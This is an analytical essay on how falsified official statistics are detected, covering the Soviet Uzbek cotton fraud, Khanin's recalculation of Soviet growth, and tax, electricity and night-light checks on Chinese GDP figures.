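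Fraud and excellent research can grow at the same time because they come largely from different people. About 110 elite universities received 70 percent of national research funding, and their average budget was 12 times that of the other thousand or so. They could stop rewarding minor papers and wait for ones in *Nature*. An ordinary university or city hospital had little chance of a breakthrough but still had to report something, so it paid for large numbers of papers or overlooked where they came from. Jilin University's retractions suggest that the division is not absolute.

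National totals add the two together. China's share of the world's invention patent applications rose from about 1 percent in 1990 to 46 percent in 2020, according to *Haste Makes Waste?*, an economic study of the subsidies. Patent counts are an imperfect measure of inventive ability, but Dang and Motohashi found that firms with more patents spent more on research and earned more, and concluded that the counts are meaningful once adjusted downwards. If subsidies inflated all of China's 1.5 million applications in 2020 by 23 percent, removing the excess would leave about 1.2 million, still twice the American number. The 23 percent estimate comes from an earlier period and covers only large and medium-sized firms, and the adjustment does not account for quality.

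Patents that Chinese firms file abroad are probably a better guide to innovation than the ones they file at home, because foreign fees and lawyers are expensive and a firm is unlikely to pay for them to protect something trivial. But foreign patents come mostly from large exporters, so counting them would miss a good invention by a small firm that sells only in China.

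## Checking Soviet figures against physical evidence

One way to check a Soviet output report was to follow the goods to the next factory. Cotton that a farm delivers has to turn up somewhere, as another enterprise's input, as stock, as an export or as waste. Soviet planners drew up tables of these flows, called material balances, to decide who should get what. An auditor can use the same table to look for goods that never arrived:

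Opening stock + output + imports = use + exports + losses + closing stock

### From cotton to cloth

Farms sell raw cotton, which is fibre still attached to its seeds. A ginnery separates the fibre, or lint, from the seed, and a textile mill spins the lint. In an invented example, farms deliver 90 tons of raw cotton but report 120, and a ginnery normally gets one-third of the weight as lint and three-fifths as seed.

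| Tons | What really happened | What 120 tons should yield | Accounts with invented losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cotton | 90 | 120 | 120 |
| Lint | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Seed | 54 | 72 | 54 |
| Waste | 6 | 8 | 36 |

The padding leaves the mill 10 tons short of lint and the oil press 18 tons short of seed. The ginnery can make its books balance by reporting 36 tons of waste, but that is 30 percent of the cotton, when about 7 percent is usual. It could instead claim that the missing 30 tons are in storage. If the farms pad by the same amount every year, the imaginary stock reaches 150 tons after five years, and someone may check the warehouse and find that the cotton isn't there.

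The test is much worse at detecting small lies. If only 5 of every 100 reported tons are fictitious, waste only has to rise to 11 percent, which a wet harvest full of leaves could explain.

Officials can also add other material to the harvest to increase its weight. In 2018 a worker at a cotton reception point in Uzbekistan told reporters that managers were adding bags of sand on the orders of the district's head, according to Kun.uz's *Cotton harvest is mixed with sand bags in Andijan* (2018). The weight recorded at the reception point would then be correct, and the ginnery would have real waste to report.

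### The Uzbek cotton affair

Uzbekistan supplied more than 60 percent of Soviet cotton, some of which went into gunpowder and missile propellant. Under Sharaf Rashidov, the republic's first secretary from 1959 to 1983, production more than doubled. Planners then demanded six million tons of raw cotton a year for the second half of the 1970s. The historian Riccardo Cucciolla writes in the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Digest* (2018) that the target seemed physically impossible, but that the survival of the republic's leaders depended on reaching it.

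The state paid for the nonexistent cotton that officials reported, and paid large bonuses for exceeding the quota. According to a June 1986 decree by Uzbekistan's party and government, quoted in *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (Cucciolla, 2017), the payments came to 2.866 billion rubles for 1978 to 1983. Of this, 1.178 billion was supposedly for wages, and officials used a significant part of the total for bribes.

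Farms could not have done this alone, because a ginnery had to confirm each delivery. Pasilov notes in *"Cotton case" in Uzbekistan* that courts convicted directors of cotton factories as well as farm chairmen, and that the heads of some ministries in Moscow also took part. Frankland reported in *The great Uzbek scandal rocks Russia* in October 1984 that 56 cotton-industry officials in the Bukhara region had lost their jobs. The mills must either have signed for lint they never received or relied on the ginneries to write it off, but there is little evidence on which was more common.

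#### How much cotton was missing

Estimates of the padding differ by a factor of more than three. The figures from 1988 come from *Up Against the "Mafia"* (Loshak, 1988), which profiles the chief investigator, Telman Gdlian, and from the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Cotton Mafia’ in Spotlight*.

| Source | Period | Cotton that did not exist (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier history cited by Cucciolla | Per year | 270,000–340,000 |
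| Hoover Institution essay | Per year | 500,000 |
| Uzbek decree of 1986 | 1978–83 | 4,548,000 (758,000 per year) |
| Loshak | One year | nearly 1,000,000 |
| Los Angeles Times | Per year | more than 1,000,000 |

The decree is the most precise source, but the leaders who issued it were blaming Rashidov, who had already died. Its average is compatible with Loshak's figure if his figure comes from an unusually bad year. The estimates range from about 5 percent of the six-million-ton target to 17 percent or slightly more. Invented losses could have hidden most of the gap at the low end of that range, but at the high end anyone who compared the ginneries' waste with earlier years would have noticed them.

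#### The investigations and the purge

The case began with bribery in Bukhara involving the heads of the regional police and trade. Gdlian arrived from Moscow in the spring of 1983. When Rashidov learned that the republic's own KGB had exposed the bribe-takers, he managed to have the agency's leaders removed from Uzbekistan. He died later that year.

The padding continued after Rashidov's death. His successor, Inamzhon Usmankhodzhaev, pledged at Rashidov's grave to produce the six million tons, and ordered the head of the government to add 240,000 tons to the reported harvest. According to Loshak, this was part of the nearly one million tons that officials invented that year.

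In June 1984 Moscow extended the inquiry to the whole republic. By January 1985, 10 of the 13 regional first secretaries had lost their posts, along with 260 city and district secretaries. From 1986 Moscow sent in hundreds of mostly Russian officials to replace Uzbeks, a campaign known as the *krasnyi desant*, or "red paratroopers". Investigators charged more than 20,000 people, and one estimate is that 58,000 were involved, directly or indirectly. The best-known defendant was Yuri Churbanov, Brezhnev's son-in-law, who had been second-in-command of the Soviet police. He received a 12-year sentence in 1988. Usmankhodzhaev was himself under arrest by October that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Uzbek Anti-Corruption Arrests Told*.

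According to the summary of Cucciolla's doctoral thesis, *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia* (2017), only part of the corruption involved cotton, and many of the officials were not Uzbeks. The number of people charged is therefore a poor guide to how many had falsified harvests.

#### From fraud to persecution

Many Uzbeks came to see the investigation as an attack on their nation, and the Soviet press gave them some reason to. In 1982 the weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* praised Akhmadzhon Adylov, who ran a huge group of farms, as a model communist. In 1988 it compared the same farms to a khan's realm. Abashin (2023), in *Zone of Silence, "Adylov Case"*, shows how journalists presented one man's alleged crimes as proof that Central Asia was backward.

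The investigators' methods were also in doubt. In 1989 a Soviet deputy prosecutor general accused Gdlian and his colleague Nikolai Ivanov of forcing confessions, including by torture. Islam Karimov, who became Uzbekistan's leader that June, set up a commission to review the cases. In February 1991 the republic's supreme court cleared 1,600 people it considered wrongly convicted and awarded them more than 1.5 million rubles.

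Karimov used the affair as an argument for independence. One regional party leader called it "a small genocide". A museum that opened in Tashkent in 2002 places it at the end of a long history of Russian and Soviet repression. The government named streets after Rashidov, and a recent article in the Tashkent Times describes the affair as his "ultimate sacrifice" in response to an impossible demand from Moscow.

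Some of the complaints are well founded, since Moscow did set the target and innocent people went to prison. But even where confessions were forced, the reported cotton was still missing. Karimov himself said in 1991 that not everyone had been convicted for nothing. Pasilov, an Uzbek historian, finds evidence in Uzbek archives of false reporting as early as the 1940s, and notes that many colleagues keep silent about the economic crimes of the republic's leaders.

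### Did satellites expose the fraud?

A popular story credits the discovery to Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982 after heading the KGB for 15 years. According to a 1988 Los Angeles Times account, Andropov wondered why cotton harvests kept rising while cotton cloth output was flat or falling. He then looked at satellite photographs and found that much of the land supposedly planted with cotton was desert.

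This would be a good example of a material balance exposing false figures, but the evidence for it is poor. The newspaper named no source for the photographs. Frankland's 1984 report mentions an investigation into the harvest statistics, but no satellites. Loshak, who wrote mainly about the chief investigator, starts with the bribes in Bukhara. Cucciolla's thesis summary also dates the exposure to the Bukhara affair, and the *Hoover Digest* essay describes the discovery without mentioning satellites. A document from Andropov's office could still confirm the story. The places to look for one are Cucciolla's 750-page thesis and *The Last Purge* (2026), Cucciolla's book on the affair from 1975 to 1991.

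Parts of the story are plausible. Prosecutors did accuse Uzbek officials of exaggerating the area they had planted and diverting money meant for new fields and irrigation, and satellite photographs could have shown that fields were missing. But officials could also overstate the harvest from fields that existed, which photographs would not have shown.

Static cloth production is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lint can be exported, stockpiled or used to make gunpowder, and mills can switch to synthetic fibres. An analyst would need figures for all of these before concluding that the cotton did not exist. I would treat the story as unconfirmed, and I think informers and bribery cases probably did more than photographs to expose the fraud.

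### Recalculating Soviet growth

In February 1987, while the purge was under way, the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasilii Selyunin applied a similar check to the whole economy. "Lukavaya tsifra" ("The Crafty Figure"), their article in the journal *Novy Mir*, argued that official statistics vastly exaggerated Soviet growth. A critic, the economist S. Dzarasov, summarised the article as finding that national income had been overstated by 13 to 15 times. That comparison started in 1928, so it included Stalin's first five-year plans.

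Official growth figures added up the value of output in rubles. Khanin relied mainly on physical series, such as tons, and combined several methods because no single one was good enough. He used six for industry, three for construction and three for national income. Khanin (2016), in *Whether Soviet Economy Needs to Be Protected by the Crafty Figures?*, compares the results with those of the Soviet statistical office and the CIA. Converted into average annual growth rates, they are:

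| Period | Official | CIA | Khanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–60 | 10.2% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| 1961–75 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| 1976–85 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 1951–85 | 6.9% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Total increase, 1951–85 | 10.2 times | 4.3 times | 3.8 times |

Over the whole period, Khanin's and the CIA's growth estimates are close, and both are far below the official figure. They differ most for the last decade, when the CIA estimated slow growth and Khanin estimated almost none.

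The comparison is not exact because the CIA measured gross national product, which includes services that the other two leave out. Without services, the CIA's figure for 1951 to 1980 is 4.45 times, compared with Khanin's 3.71 and the official 8.55. Khanin's tables also give two different figures for the CIA's estimate of growth from 1976 to 1980, 9 percent and 14 percent. The higher figure would raise the CIA's total to about 4.5 times.

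#### What critics said of each

Khanin's main objection to the CIA's estimates is that they used official ruble figures for some of industry and for all investment. The CIA estimated that machinery output rose 90 percent in the 1970s, while ferrous metals output rose 28 percent and non-ferrous metals output 51 percent. Khanin considers this impossible because machines are made of metal. The mismatch is a good reason to suspect the machinery figure, but it doesn't disprove it. The value of machinery per ton of metal would have had to rise by roughly 2 to 4 percent a year, and a country that was starting to make computers might have managed some of that.

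In 1988 the CIA admitted mistakes in its investment estimates but defended its overall growth figures. Three years later, five economists reviewed its work for the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives. They called Khanin's method naive and said nobody could reproduce his results. Khanin replies that Alec Nove had reconstructed them in 1984 from just two articles, and that a book with nearly all the calculations came out in 1991. He also suggests that the committee chose the panel to protect the CIA, but offers little evidence.

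M. Eidelman, a former official of the Soviet statistical office, gave Khanin's estimates stronger support. In 1992 and 1993 Eidelman published calculations from the office's primary data, and found even less growth than Khanin had. Two other specialists criticised Khanin's methods but thought his results much more reliable than the official ones. This account of the dispute is Khanin's own, so it may favour him.

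Khanin acknowledges that physical series also have a serious weakness. A ton of steel counts the same whether its quality is good or bad, and the Soviet Union published few or no physical figures for weapons, electronics and instruments. If quality improved or these industries grew unusually fast, an estimate based on tons would be too low.

### Padding and hidden inflation

Figures in physical units could also contain pripiski, as the cotton figures did. Western researchers, beginning with the economist Naum Jasny, still generally trusted Soviet figures in tons more than those in rubles, because the ruble totals included price increases that the statistical office counted as growth.

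Suppose a factory makes 1,000 tractors at 10,000 rubles each. The next year it replaces them with a "new" model that is 5 percent better and costs 13,000 rubles, and again makes 1,000. The official value of output rises 30 percent, while real output rises 5 percent. A material balance would show nothing missing, because all the tractors exist. Somebody can detect the distortion only by comparing the value of the output with the number and quality of the machines.

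Hidden inflation of this kind would need to average only 2.8 percent a year to turn Khanin's estimate of fourfold growth since 1950 into the official figure of tenfold. Overstating output by the same proportion every year, by contrast, does not change the growth rate, a principle known as Nove's "law of equal cheating."

Even a sharp rise in padding could not explain the gap. If every Soviet manager had reported honestly in 1950 and then padded their figures by 25 percent (the average in the court cases from the 1940s) in 1985, Khanin's increase of 3.8 times would have appeared in the statistics as 4.8 times, still less than half the official figure.

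The cotton affair hardly affected national growth. Cotton made up a little over a fifth of Uzbekistan's economy, so if 13 percent of the harvest was fictitious, the republic's output was overstated by roughly 3 percent. The effect on the Soviet Union as a whole was far smaller. The padding mainly harmed the state, which paid for the missing cotton, and anyone who needed that cotton.

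## Checking Chinese growth figures against taxes, electricity and night lights

In 2007 Li Keqiang, who ran Liaoning province and later became China's premier, told American diplomats that GDP figures were "man-made" and therefore unreliable. He preferred to follow electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans. Railways charge by weight and banks charge interest, so someone would lose money if those figures were false.

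Economists have since checked Chinese growth figures in much the same way, using more indicators. Some find no exaggeration, while others think recent growth was only about half the official rate.

### How the test works and how it can fail

The simplest version is a regression, which finds the line that best fits past data:

Reported growth = a + b × growth of the indicator + gap

Economists estimate a and b from years or places whose figures they trust, then apply the formula to those whose figures they doubt. If the formula predicts 6 percent growth from electricity use and a province reports 9 percent, the gap is 3 percentage points.

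A gap can also appear when every figure is true. Suppose a province's output and electricity use always grew at the same rate while its factories and services expanded together. Then services pull ahead:

| | Output, year 1 | Output, year 2 | Electricity, year 1 | Electricity, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 50 | 51 | 50 | 51 |
| Services | 50 | 55 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | 106 | 60 | 62 |
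| Growth | | 6% | | 3.3% |

Anyone still using the old formula would find 2.7 points of exaggeration. This problem arises in China, where services grew from about 43 percent of GDP in 2007 to 52 percent in 2017.

Official figures can also be wrong on one measure and right on another. Equal cheating, in Nove's sense, overstates the size of the economy but not its growth. If true growth is 8, 2 and 8 percent over three years and officials report 6 percent each year, both the true and reported figures show the economy growing by about 19 percent in total, so the reports are wrong only about how steady growth was. But if true growth is 8, 3 and 3 percent and officials still report 6, reported GDP ends up 4 percent too high. The economist Jason Furman warned that smoothing and exaggeration are easy to confuse when a slowdown turns out to be permanent.

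### Electricity use when leaders change

*Juking the Stats?* (Wallace, 2014) looks for exaggeration when provincial leaders had most reason to exaggerate. It subtracts each province's growth in electricity consumption from its reported GDP growth, then compares this gap in years when the province changed its party secretary or governor with the gap in other years. A gradual shift towards services should not make the gap jump in exactly those years.

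In data for 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, the difference was about one percentage point larger in years with a change of leader. In quarterly data, it was 1.2 to 1.6 points larger. An increase of that size could place a middling province with 10 percent growth among the best performers.

The annual estimate has a margin of error of about one point, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to two points. It is also unclear whether outgoing leaders exaggerated growth to win promotion or new leaders did so to make a good impression. The quarterly data point somewhat towards the outgoing leaders, because reported GDP growth fell relative to electricity growth in the year after a change of leader. A successor benefits from a low starting point, as Liaoning's new leaders did when they admitted their predecessors' false revenue.

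Leaders might instead have stimulated the real economy before a change of leadership, in ways that used little electricity. Wallace checked the likeliest sectors, services and construction, and the result held. But politics can also distort electricity figures. Around 2000 China under-reported its coal use because the government had ordered small mines to close, and a correction in 2002 made the electricity series jump.

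In early 2009, during the global financial crisis, China's electricity production was 10 percent lower than a year earlier, yet official GDP growth had slowed only to 6.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. False reporting could explain the gap, but so could the collapse in exports, which hit factories hardest, because factories use a lot of electricity. Wallace thought it would be hasty to infer fraud from one episode, and looked for repeated cases across the provinces.

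The provincial result concerns the timing of reported growth. If a province adds a percentage point to its growth figure one year and subtracts it the next, its long-run growth rate is still correct. Good Authority, a political science site, noted that the findings do not mean Chinese figures are biased over longer periods.

*Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems* (Jiang and Wallace, 2017) later replaced electricity with a "plausible growth rate" from a machine-learning model, which makes the test less dependent on one indicator. But such a model learns what is normal from existing data, and if those data contain habitual exaggeration, it will treat the exaggeration as normal.

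### Rebuilding output from tax receipts

Chen and colleagues used value-added tax to estimate long-run growth. Until 2018 nearly all industrial firms paid it at 17 percent, and before 2016 three-quarters of the money went to the central government. A province that reported false tax receipts would therefore have owed the central government money it had not collected. This was a strong deterrent, but Liaoning and Inner Mongolia still inflated their revenue.

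If the tax rate and its enforcement stay the same, tax receipts should grow as fast as output. From 2009 to 2016, tax receipts from industry grew by an average of 5.3 percent a year, while official industrial output grew by 8.7 percent. Industry makes up about a third of the Chinese economy, so correcting this 3.4-point gap takes about 1.1 points off annual GDP growth. Wholesale and retail tax receipts also grew more slowly than official output, and correcting those sectors as well raises the total reduction to 1.5 points.

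Adjusting construction output brings it to 1.8 points, but this step does not use tax data. Chen and colleagues accepted the official figures for consumption and net exports, so their lower estimate of output implied lower investment. Much investment is construction, so they reduced construction output too, which lowered GDP and investment again. They repeated the adjustment until the accounts balanced.

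The National Bureau of Statistics usually subtracts about 5 percent from the provinces' combined GDP, and these estimates are for growth after that correction. The bureau corrects investment far more. In 2016 the provinces' combined investment exceeded the national figure by about 13 percent of GDP. The corrections seem to have been roughly right until 2007 or 2008. After that, local exaggeration grew, but the bureau kept subtracting about the same share of GDP. By 2016 official GDP, adjusted for inflation, was about 13 percent higher than the tax-based estimate.

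The bureau may have been unable or unwilling to do more, since its head ranks well below many provincial party secretaries. It does not publish corrected figures for individual provinces, perhaps to avoid embarrassing their leaders. It also restricted outside researchers' access to its survey of individual industrial firms after 2007, which made its corrections harder to check.

#### How much of the gap is real?

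David Dollar, an economist who commented on the study, suspected that changes in tax policy explained part of the gap. China restored tax exemptions for many exporters during the financial crisis, so exports could recover without bringing in more tax. The researchers had counted receipts before subtracting export rebates, but this did not correct for exemptions, because exempt firms pay no tax to be rebated.

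They also made a second estimate that can avoid tax data altogether. They measured how industrial output in each province had moved with electricity, rail freight, foreign trade and other indicators from 2000 to 2007, then used the same relationships to predict output in later years. Dollar compared the results with the tax method:

| Period | Overstatement of growth, tax method (points a year) | Overstatement of growth, prediction without tax or light data (points a year) |
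|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 3.3 | −0.4 |
| 2012–16 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2010–16 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The methods give very different estimates for the recovery from the crisis but fairly similar ones afterwards. Dollar concluded that the robust finding is an overstatement of about one percentage point a year. That is reasonable, although the prediction method's estimate could be too low, because provinces were already exaggerating before 2008 and the method can detect only the increase since then.

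The pattern across provinces is better evidence than the national averages. Both methods find little error in the big coastal provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Shandong, but an overstatement of at least 5 percent in ten northeastern and inland provinces. In Guangdong, a major exporting province, tax-based growth for 2009 to 2015 matches the official rate. If exemptions for exporters caused most of the tax gap, the gap would be largest on the coast.

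When Chen and colleagues predicted each province's total GDP instead of its industrial output, official growth in 2015 appeared more than 5 percentage points too high. They distrusted this result because the economy was shifting toward services, which their indicators track less well than factories.

Both methods measure growth in yuan, before adjusting for inflation, so they cannot detect hidden inflation like that in the Soviet ruble figures. They also provide little evidence about the size of the economy, because the adjustments start from an official figure.

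### Growth seen from space

Satellites record how brightly a country shines at night, and governments would find it hard to falsify the pictures. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared light with reported GDP in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. In simplified form, the equation is:

ln(GDP) = β × ln(light) + δ × autocracy × ln(light) + country effect + year effect + other factors + error

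The variable "Autocracy" is 1 for an autocracy and 0 for a democracy. β is the percentage increase in reported GDP that goes with one percent more light in a democracy, and δ is the extra increase that an autocracy reports. If β is 0.20 and δ is 0.07, a democracy reports 2 percent growth when light increases by 10 percent, and an autocracy reports 2.7 percent. If the same increase in light means the same real growth in both, the autocracy has exaggerated its growth by δ ÷ β, or 35 percent.

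Martinez estimates that the average autocracy overstates its growth rate by 35 percent. If China did the same, official growth of 5 percent would mean actual growth of 3.7 percent, but an average across dozens of countries is a poor guide to any one of them.

The main assumption is that light and output have the same relationship in democracies and autocracies. A new suburb adds a lot of light, while an oil well adds little for its value, so differences in what countries produce could look like fraud. Martinez controlled for many differences between countries, and the gap between democracies and autocracies remained.

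Problems with the satellites could distort the estimate in either direction. The older sensors could not register extra light in city centres that were already very bright. Rich democracies have many such cities, so they would seem to produce more GDP for each recorded increase in light, which would hide some of the autocracies' exaggeration. Random errors in the light data make the link between light and GDP look weaker than it is. If the true β were 0.30 everywhere, but errors reduced it to 0.20 in democracies and 0.27 in autocracies, the result would look like 35 percent exaggeration.

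Sensor errors would not easily explain the rest of the pattern. The gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, where Martinez works, the exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government consumption. It was absent from foreign trade, which other countries also record. China's provinces also exaggerated investment most. Autocracies probably overstate growth on average, but the 35 percent figure is less certain.

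#### Lights that support the official figures

Not all night-light studies of China itself find that official growth is exaggerated. Clark, Dawson and colleagues (2017), in *Chinese Economic Growth Doesn’t Appear Overstated*, used lights to estimate growth from 2012 onwards. Their estimate was never appreciably below the official rate, and in many years it was higher.

China's growth figures for 2015 drew doubts because official growth slipped only from 7.2 percent to 6.8 percent in a year when the stock market crashed and China devalued its currency. Fortune (2015) reported that a proxy index from Capital Economics, a research firm, put third-quarter growth closer to 4.5 percent. The index was similar to Li Keqiang's set of indicators. Such indices are sensitive to heavy industry, since a steel mill uses far more freight and electricity than a restaurant with the same sales. Responding to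 the doubts in a piece for the New York Fed, Clark and colleagues said their analysis did not support the claims of exaggeration that people based on such indices.

Yingyao Hu and Jiaxiong Yao also used satellite data but reached almost the opposite conclusion. In the discussion of the tax study, the economist Jonathan Wright said that Hu and Yao, without using any Chinese data, had found roughly twice as much misreporting as Chen and colleagues. Since studies of light disagree this much, the answer must depend heavily on how researchers estimate output from light.

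A change of satellite also made the 2010 readings incomparable with earlier ones, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate that year from the years on either side. 2010 was one of the two years in which their main methods disagreed most.

### Imports, household budgets and smooth growth

When China's economy speeds up, it buys more from abroad, and the sellers' customs offices record the shipments. In 2015, John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel of the San Francisco Fed used these foreign records to test China's own statistics. If Chinese officials had invented an indicator, it should not rise and fall with other countries' recorded exports to China.

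They found that GDP followed this outside evidence much better after 2008 than before, although a combination of other indicators did better still. This finding and the tax study's finding that exaggeration increased after 2008 can both be true. If growth falls from 9 percent to 6 and officials report 10 and 7, the figures track the slowdown perfectly but are a point too high throughout. Imports are also a weak test of average growth, since a country can start making parts that it used to import.

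Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and Miao Liu checked growth against family budgets in *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?* (2016). As families get richer, they spend a smaller share of their budgets on necessities such as grain. Suppose a family spends 38 percent of its budget on food, while a neighbour that can afford 10 percent less spends 40 percent. If official figures show that average consumption has risen by 10 percent, the average food share should fall by about two percentage points. If it falls by only one, consumption has probably risen by about 5 percent, and the rest of the increase in spending went to higher prices.

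By this test, official statistics understated consumption growth and overstated inflation in the 1990s, then did the reverse in the 2000s. Nakamura and colleagues concluded that the official figures are a smoothed version of reality. The method needs no GDP data, but it assumes stable tastes. A new fashion for eating out, for example, could also change the food share.

Industrial data for later years show smoothing more plainly. Rhodium Group, a research firm, combined 103 official series on industrial output into one index. According to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘smoothing’ of economic data is distorting global growth and policy responses*, the index grew by 0 to 1 percent in the summer of 2015 and by 10 to 11 percent in early 2017. Official GDP growth was 6.9 percent in the first period and 6.8 percent in the second. Industry is a third of the economy, so a 10-point swing in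 its growth should move GDP growth by about 3 points unless other sectors offset it. Since the index was unusually low in one period and high in the other, it is good evidence of smoothing but not of exaggerated average growth.

Much of the smoothing could happen in the adjustment for inflation. Eswar Prasad, an economist who has worked on China, observed that Chinese growth fluctuates when measured in yuan and becomes smooth only after this adjustment.

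| Method | What it can show about average growth | What it can show about ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity around leadership changes | Very little | Whether provinces inflate growth at particular times |
| Tax receipts | Growth in yuan, if tax rules and enforcement stay the same | Less reliable when tax rules change |
| Night lights | Real growth, if light keeps the same relation to output | Limited by errors in yearly readings |
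| Partners' exports | Little | Whether official data follow booms and slumps |
| Household budgets | Real consumption growth, if tastes are stable | Whether official consumption and inflation are too smooth |

The San Francisco Fed also publishes a regular tracker that combines eight indicators, including electricity, exports and retail sales. The bank's *How Severe Is China's Slowdown?* explains that its economists first remove each indicator's long-term trend. The tracker therefore shows whether growth is above or below its usual rate, but it would not reveal whether officials exaggerated growth by 2 percentage points every year.

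None of these methods measures the size of the whole economy. To do that, researchers have to go through the national accounts sector by sector, as Rhodium Group did for *Broken Abacus?*, published in 2015 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. *Broken Abacus?* found that China probably understated its GDP, judged by the statistical standards of the leading economies. Official growth figures could still be too high, since an economy can be larger than its statistics show and also grow more slowly than they show.

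### Is China still growing at 5 percent?

China reported growth of 5 percent for 2024 and set a target of "around 5 percent" for 2025. Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, explain in their note *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* that many observers are sceptical because the rate is high for a country close to deflation and in a long property slump.

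Rhodium Group, among the most outspoken sceptics, put growth in 2024 at 2.4 to 2.8 percent. Rhodium's *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* (2025) argues that the economy probably shrank in 2022, when the official growth figure was 3 percent. It adds that Chinese censors silenced economists who suggested that growth had been about three percentage points below the official rate for three years. An error of that size would leave official GDP about 9 percent too high by the end of that period.

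Other outside estimates are much closer to the official figure. *China's economic data is famously unreliable* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Goldman Sachs and Citigroup both calculated growth of about 5 percent for 2024.

Rhodium Group's evidence is strongest on demand within China. Property has collapsed since 2021, consumption is weak and prices have been falling. But exports also count towards GDP, and Rhodium describes a soaring trade surplus, so weak spending at home does not rule out fairly fast growth. Rhodium also takes Beijing's interest rate cuts and emergency spending as evidence that it is missing its targets, but a government might do both in order to meet them.

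Errors in the price index are unlikely to explain the whole difference. If GDP in yuan grows 4 percent while prices fall 1 percent, real growth is about 5 percent. For real growth to be only 2.5 percent, prices would have to rise about 1.5 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the deflation that Rhodium Group describes. Rhodium's estimate therefore requires a large error in the yuan figures as well.

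Forecasts do not prove that China's growth figures are accurate either. Economists in a January 2025 Reuters survey expected growth of 4.5 percent that year, and the IMF still projected 4.8 percent in October. By December, China looked likely to reach its 5 percent target, according to Yicai's *Can We Really Believe China's GDP Numbers?* (2025). The forecasts were close, but the IMF relies on official data, so it was largely predicting what the statistics bureau would publish.

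The estimates from 2010 to 2016 make some exaggeration today plausible, and the strong evidence of smoothing gives more reason to doubt steady growth of 5 percent during a property collapse. But the claim that growth is overstated by more than 2 points a year rests mainly on the work of one firm, and the earlier methods agreed on an overstatement of only about one point. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal said in 2025 that none of the alternative measures was generally accepted as superior or truly reliable.

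China's leaders may not know the true growth rate themselves. Rhodium Group thinks the leaders have some private data but no secret set of accurate national accounts, because compiling even one set is an enormous job. Prasad recalled a senior official, apparently at the central bank, who distrusted the statistics bureau's numbers, calculated an alternative and presented it to China's cabinet. Two weeks later the bureau wrote to tell the official that no other institution could legally collect GDP data.

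## When the Soviet state punished false reports and when it tolerated them

Soviet managers whom party investigators caught padding reports usually kept their careers. Harrison finds two enforcement regimes in the archives. Under "zero tolerance", which appeared only in 1946–47 and 1961, the leadership wanted offenders punished. At other times, the authorities mostly let them off.

### The trials of 1946 and 1947

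The secret decree of July 1946 accused prosecutors and courts of "liberalism" towards managers who padded their reports. Between October 1946 and January 1947, prosecutors took 249 people to court and convicted 242. Most went to prison, and courts sentenced four to death with Moscow's approval. A handful received suspended sentences or forced labour at their own workplace on reduced pay, and Moscow appealed against these penalties as too lenient.

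The campaign faded quickly. In Russia the number of trials fell every month after October, and in June 1947 the republic's justice minister asked to stop sending monthly reports. He wrote that there were hardly any new cases and that none concerned fraud committed since the decree. Soviet campaigns against other crimes faded in the same way, so prosecutors had probably just moved on, though the trials may instead have frightened managers into honesty for a while.

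The campaign was also tiny by Stalin's standards, with only 160 trials. A drive against bribery that began in May 1946 led to more than 5,000 sentences in 1947. After a new law on the theft of state property, courts jailed more than 300,000 people for six years or longer in 1948 alone.

#### What made a sentence longer

Sentences varied widely. Nobody went to prison in nine of the 58 trials that Harrison could compare, while in 11 the heaviest sentence was death or ten years, the longest prison term available. Harrison used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of a case affected the sentence, holding the other features constant.

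| Feature of the case | Average sentence in the trial | Heaviest sentence in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra defendant | 4–5 months longer | 10–13 months longer |
| Each doubling of the distance from Moscow | 7–9 months longer | No clear effect |
| Trial held in Russia, not another republic | Up to 15 months shorter | About 23 months shorter |

By these estimates, members of a ring of six received sentences about two years longer on average than a manager who acted alone. Harrison concludes that the courts punished conspiracy separately from the fraud, and punished ringleaders most severely.

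The figure for ringleaders is probably too high, because the heaviest of several sentences tends to be heavier than a single one. Suppose judges choose at random between two, four and six years. A lone defendant gets four years on average, but the heavier of two sentences averages 4.9 years, even though the judges did not punish conspiracy at all. The effect on average sentences does not have this problem.

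Harrison thinks that managers near Moscow or inside Russia got lighter sentences because they had better connections or mattered more to the regime. The leniency in Russia may well be real, because Russia's justice ministry probably described its more serious cases, which should have made Russian sentences look heavier. But the summaries do not record who had powerful friends, and judges in different republics may have had different habits. Being near Moscow and being in Russia also overlap too much to separate their effects. Only five of the 59 trials came from the fifth of the population living closest to the capital.

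The evidence that bigger frauds brought longer sentences is weaker still. The average sentence seemed to rise by a year for every extra 16 percentage points of the plan that a defendant faked, but the summaries give that percentage for only ten trials. They give the loss in rubles for 29 trials, and its size made no clear difference to the sentence. Because so many trials lack these figures, the number of defendants might partly reflect how serious the crime was.

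### What the party did with the managers it caught

The cases that party investigators handled cost the state more than ten times as much, on average, as those that went to trial, yet the punishments were much lighter. Four in five led to reassignment or a milder penalty, usually a reprimand. "Removal from post" meant a move to another job in the same ministry, sometimes at the same rank. In the remaining fifth, the ministry dismissed the manager or the party expelled him, which ended his career and made it possible to put him on trial.

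Investigators considered prosecution in only about a dozen of the 88 cases. Even then, some prosecutors dropped the charges because the manager had changed jobs or the party had already disciplined him.

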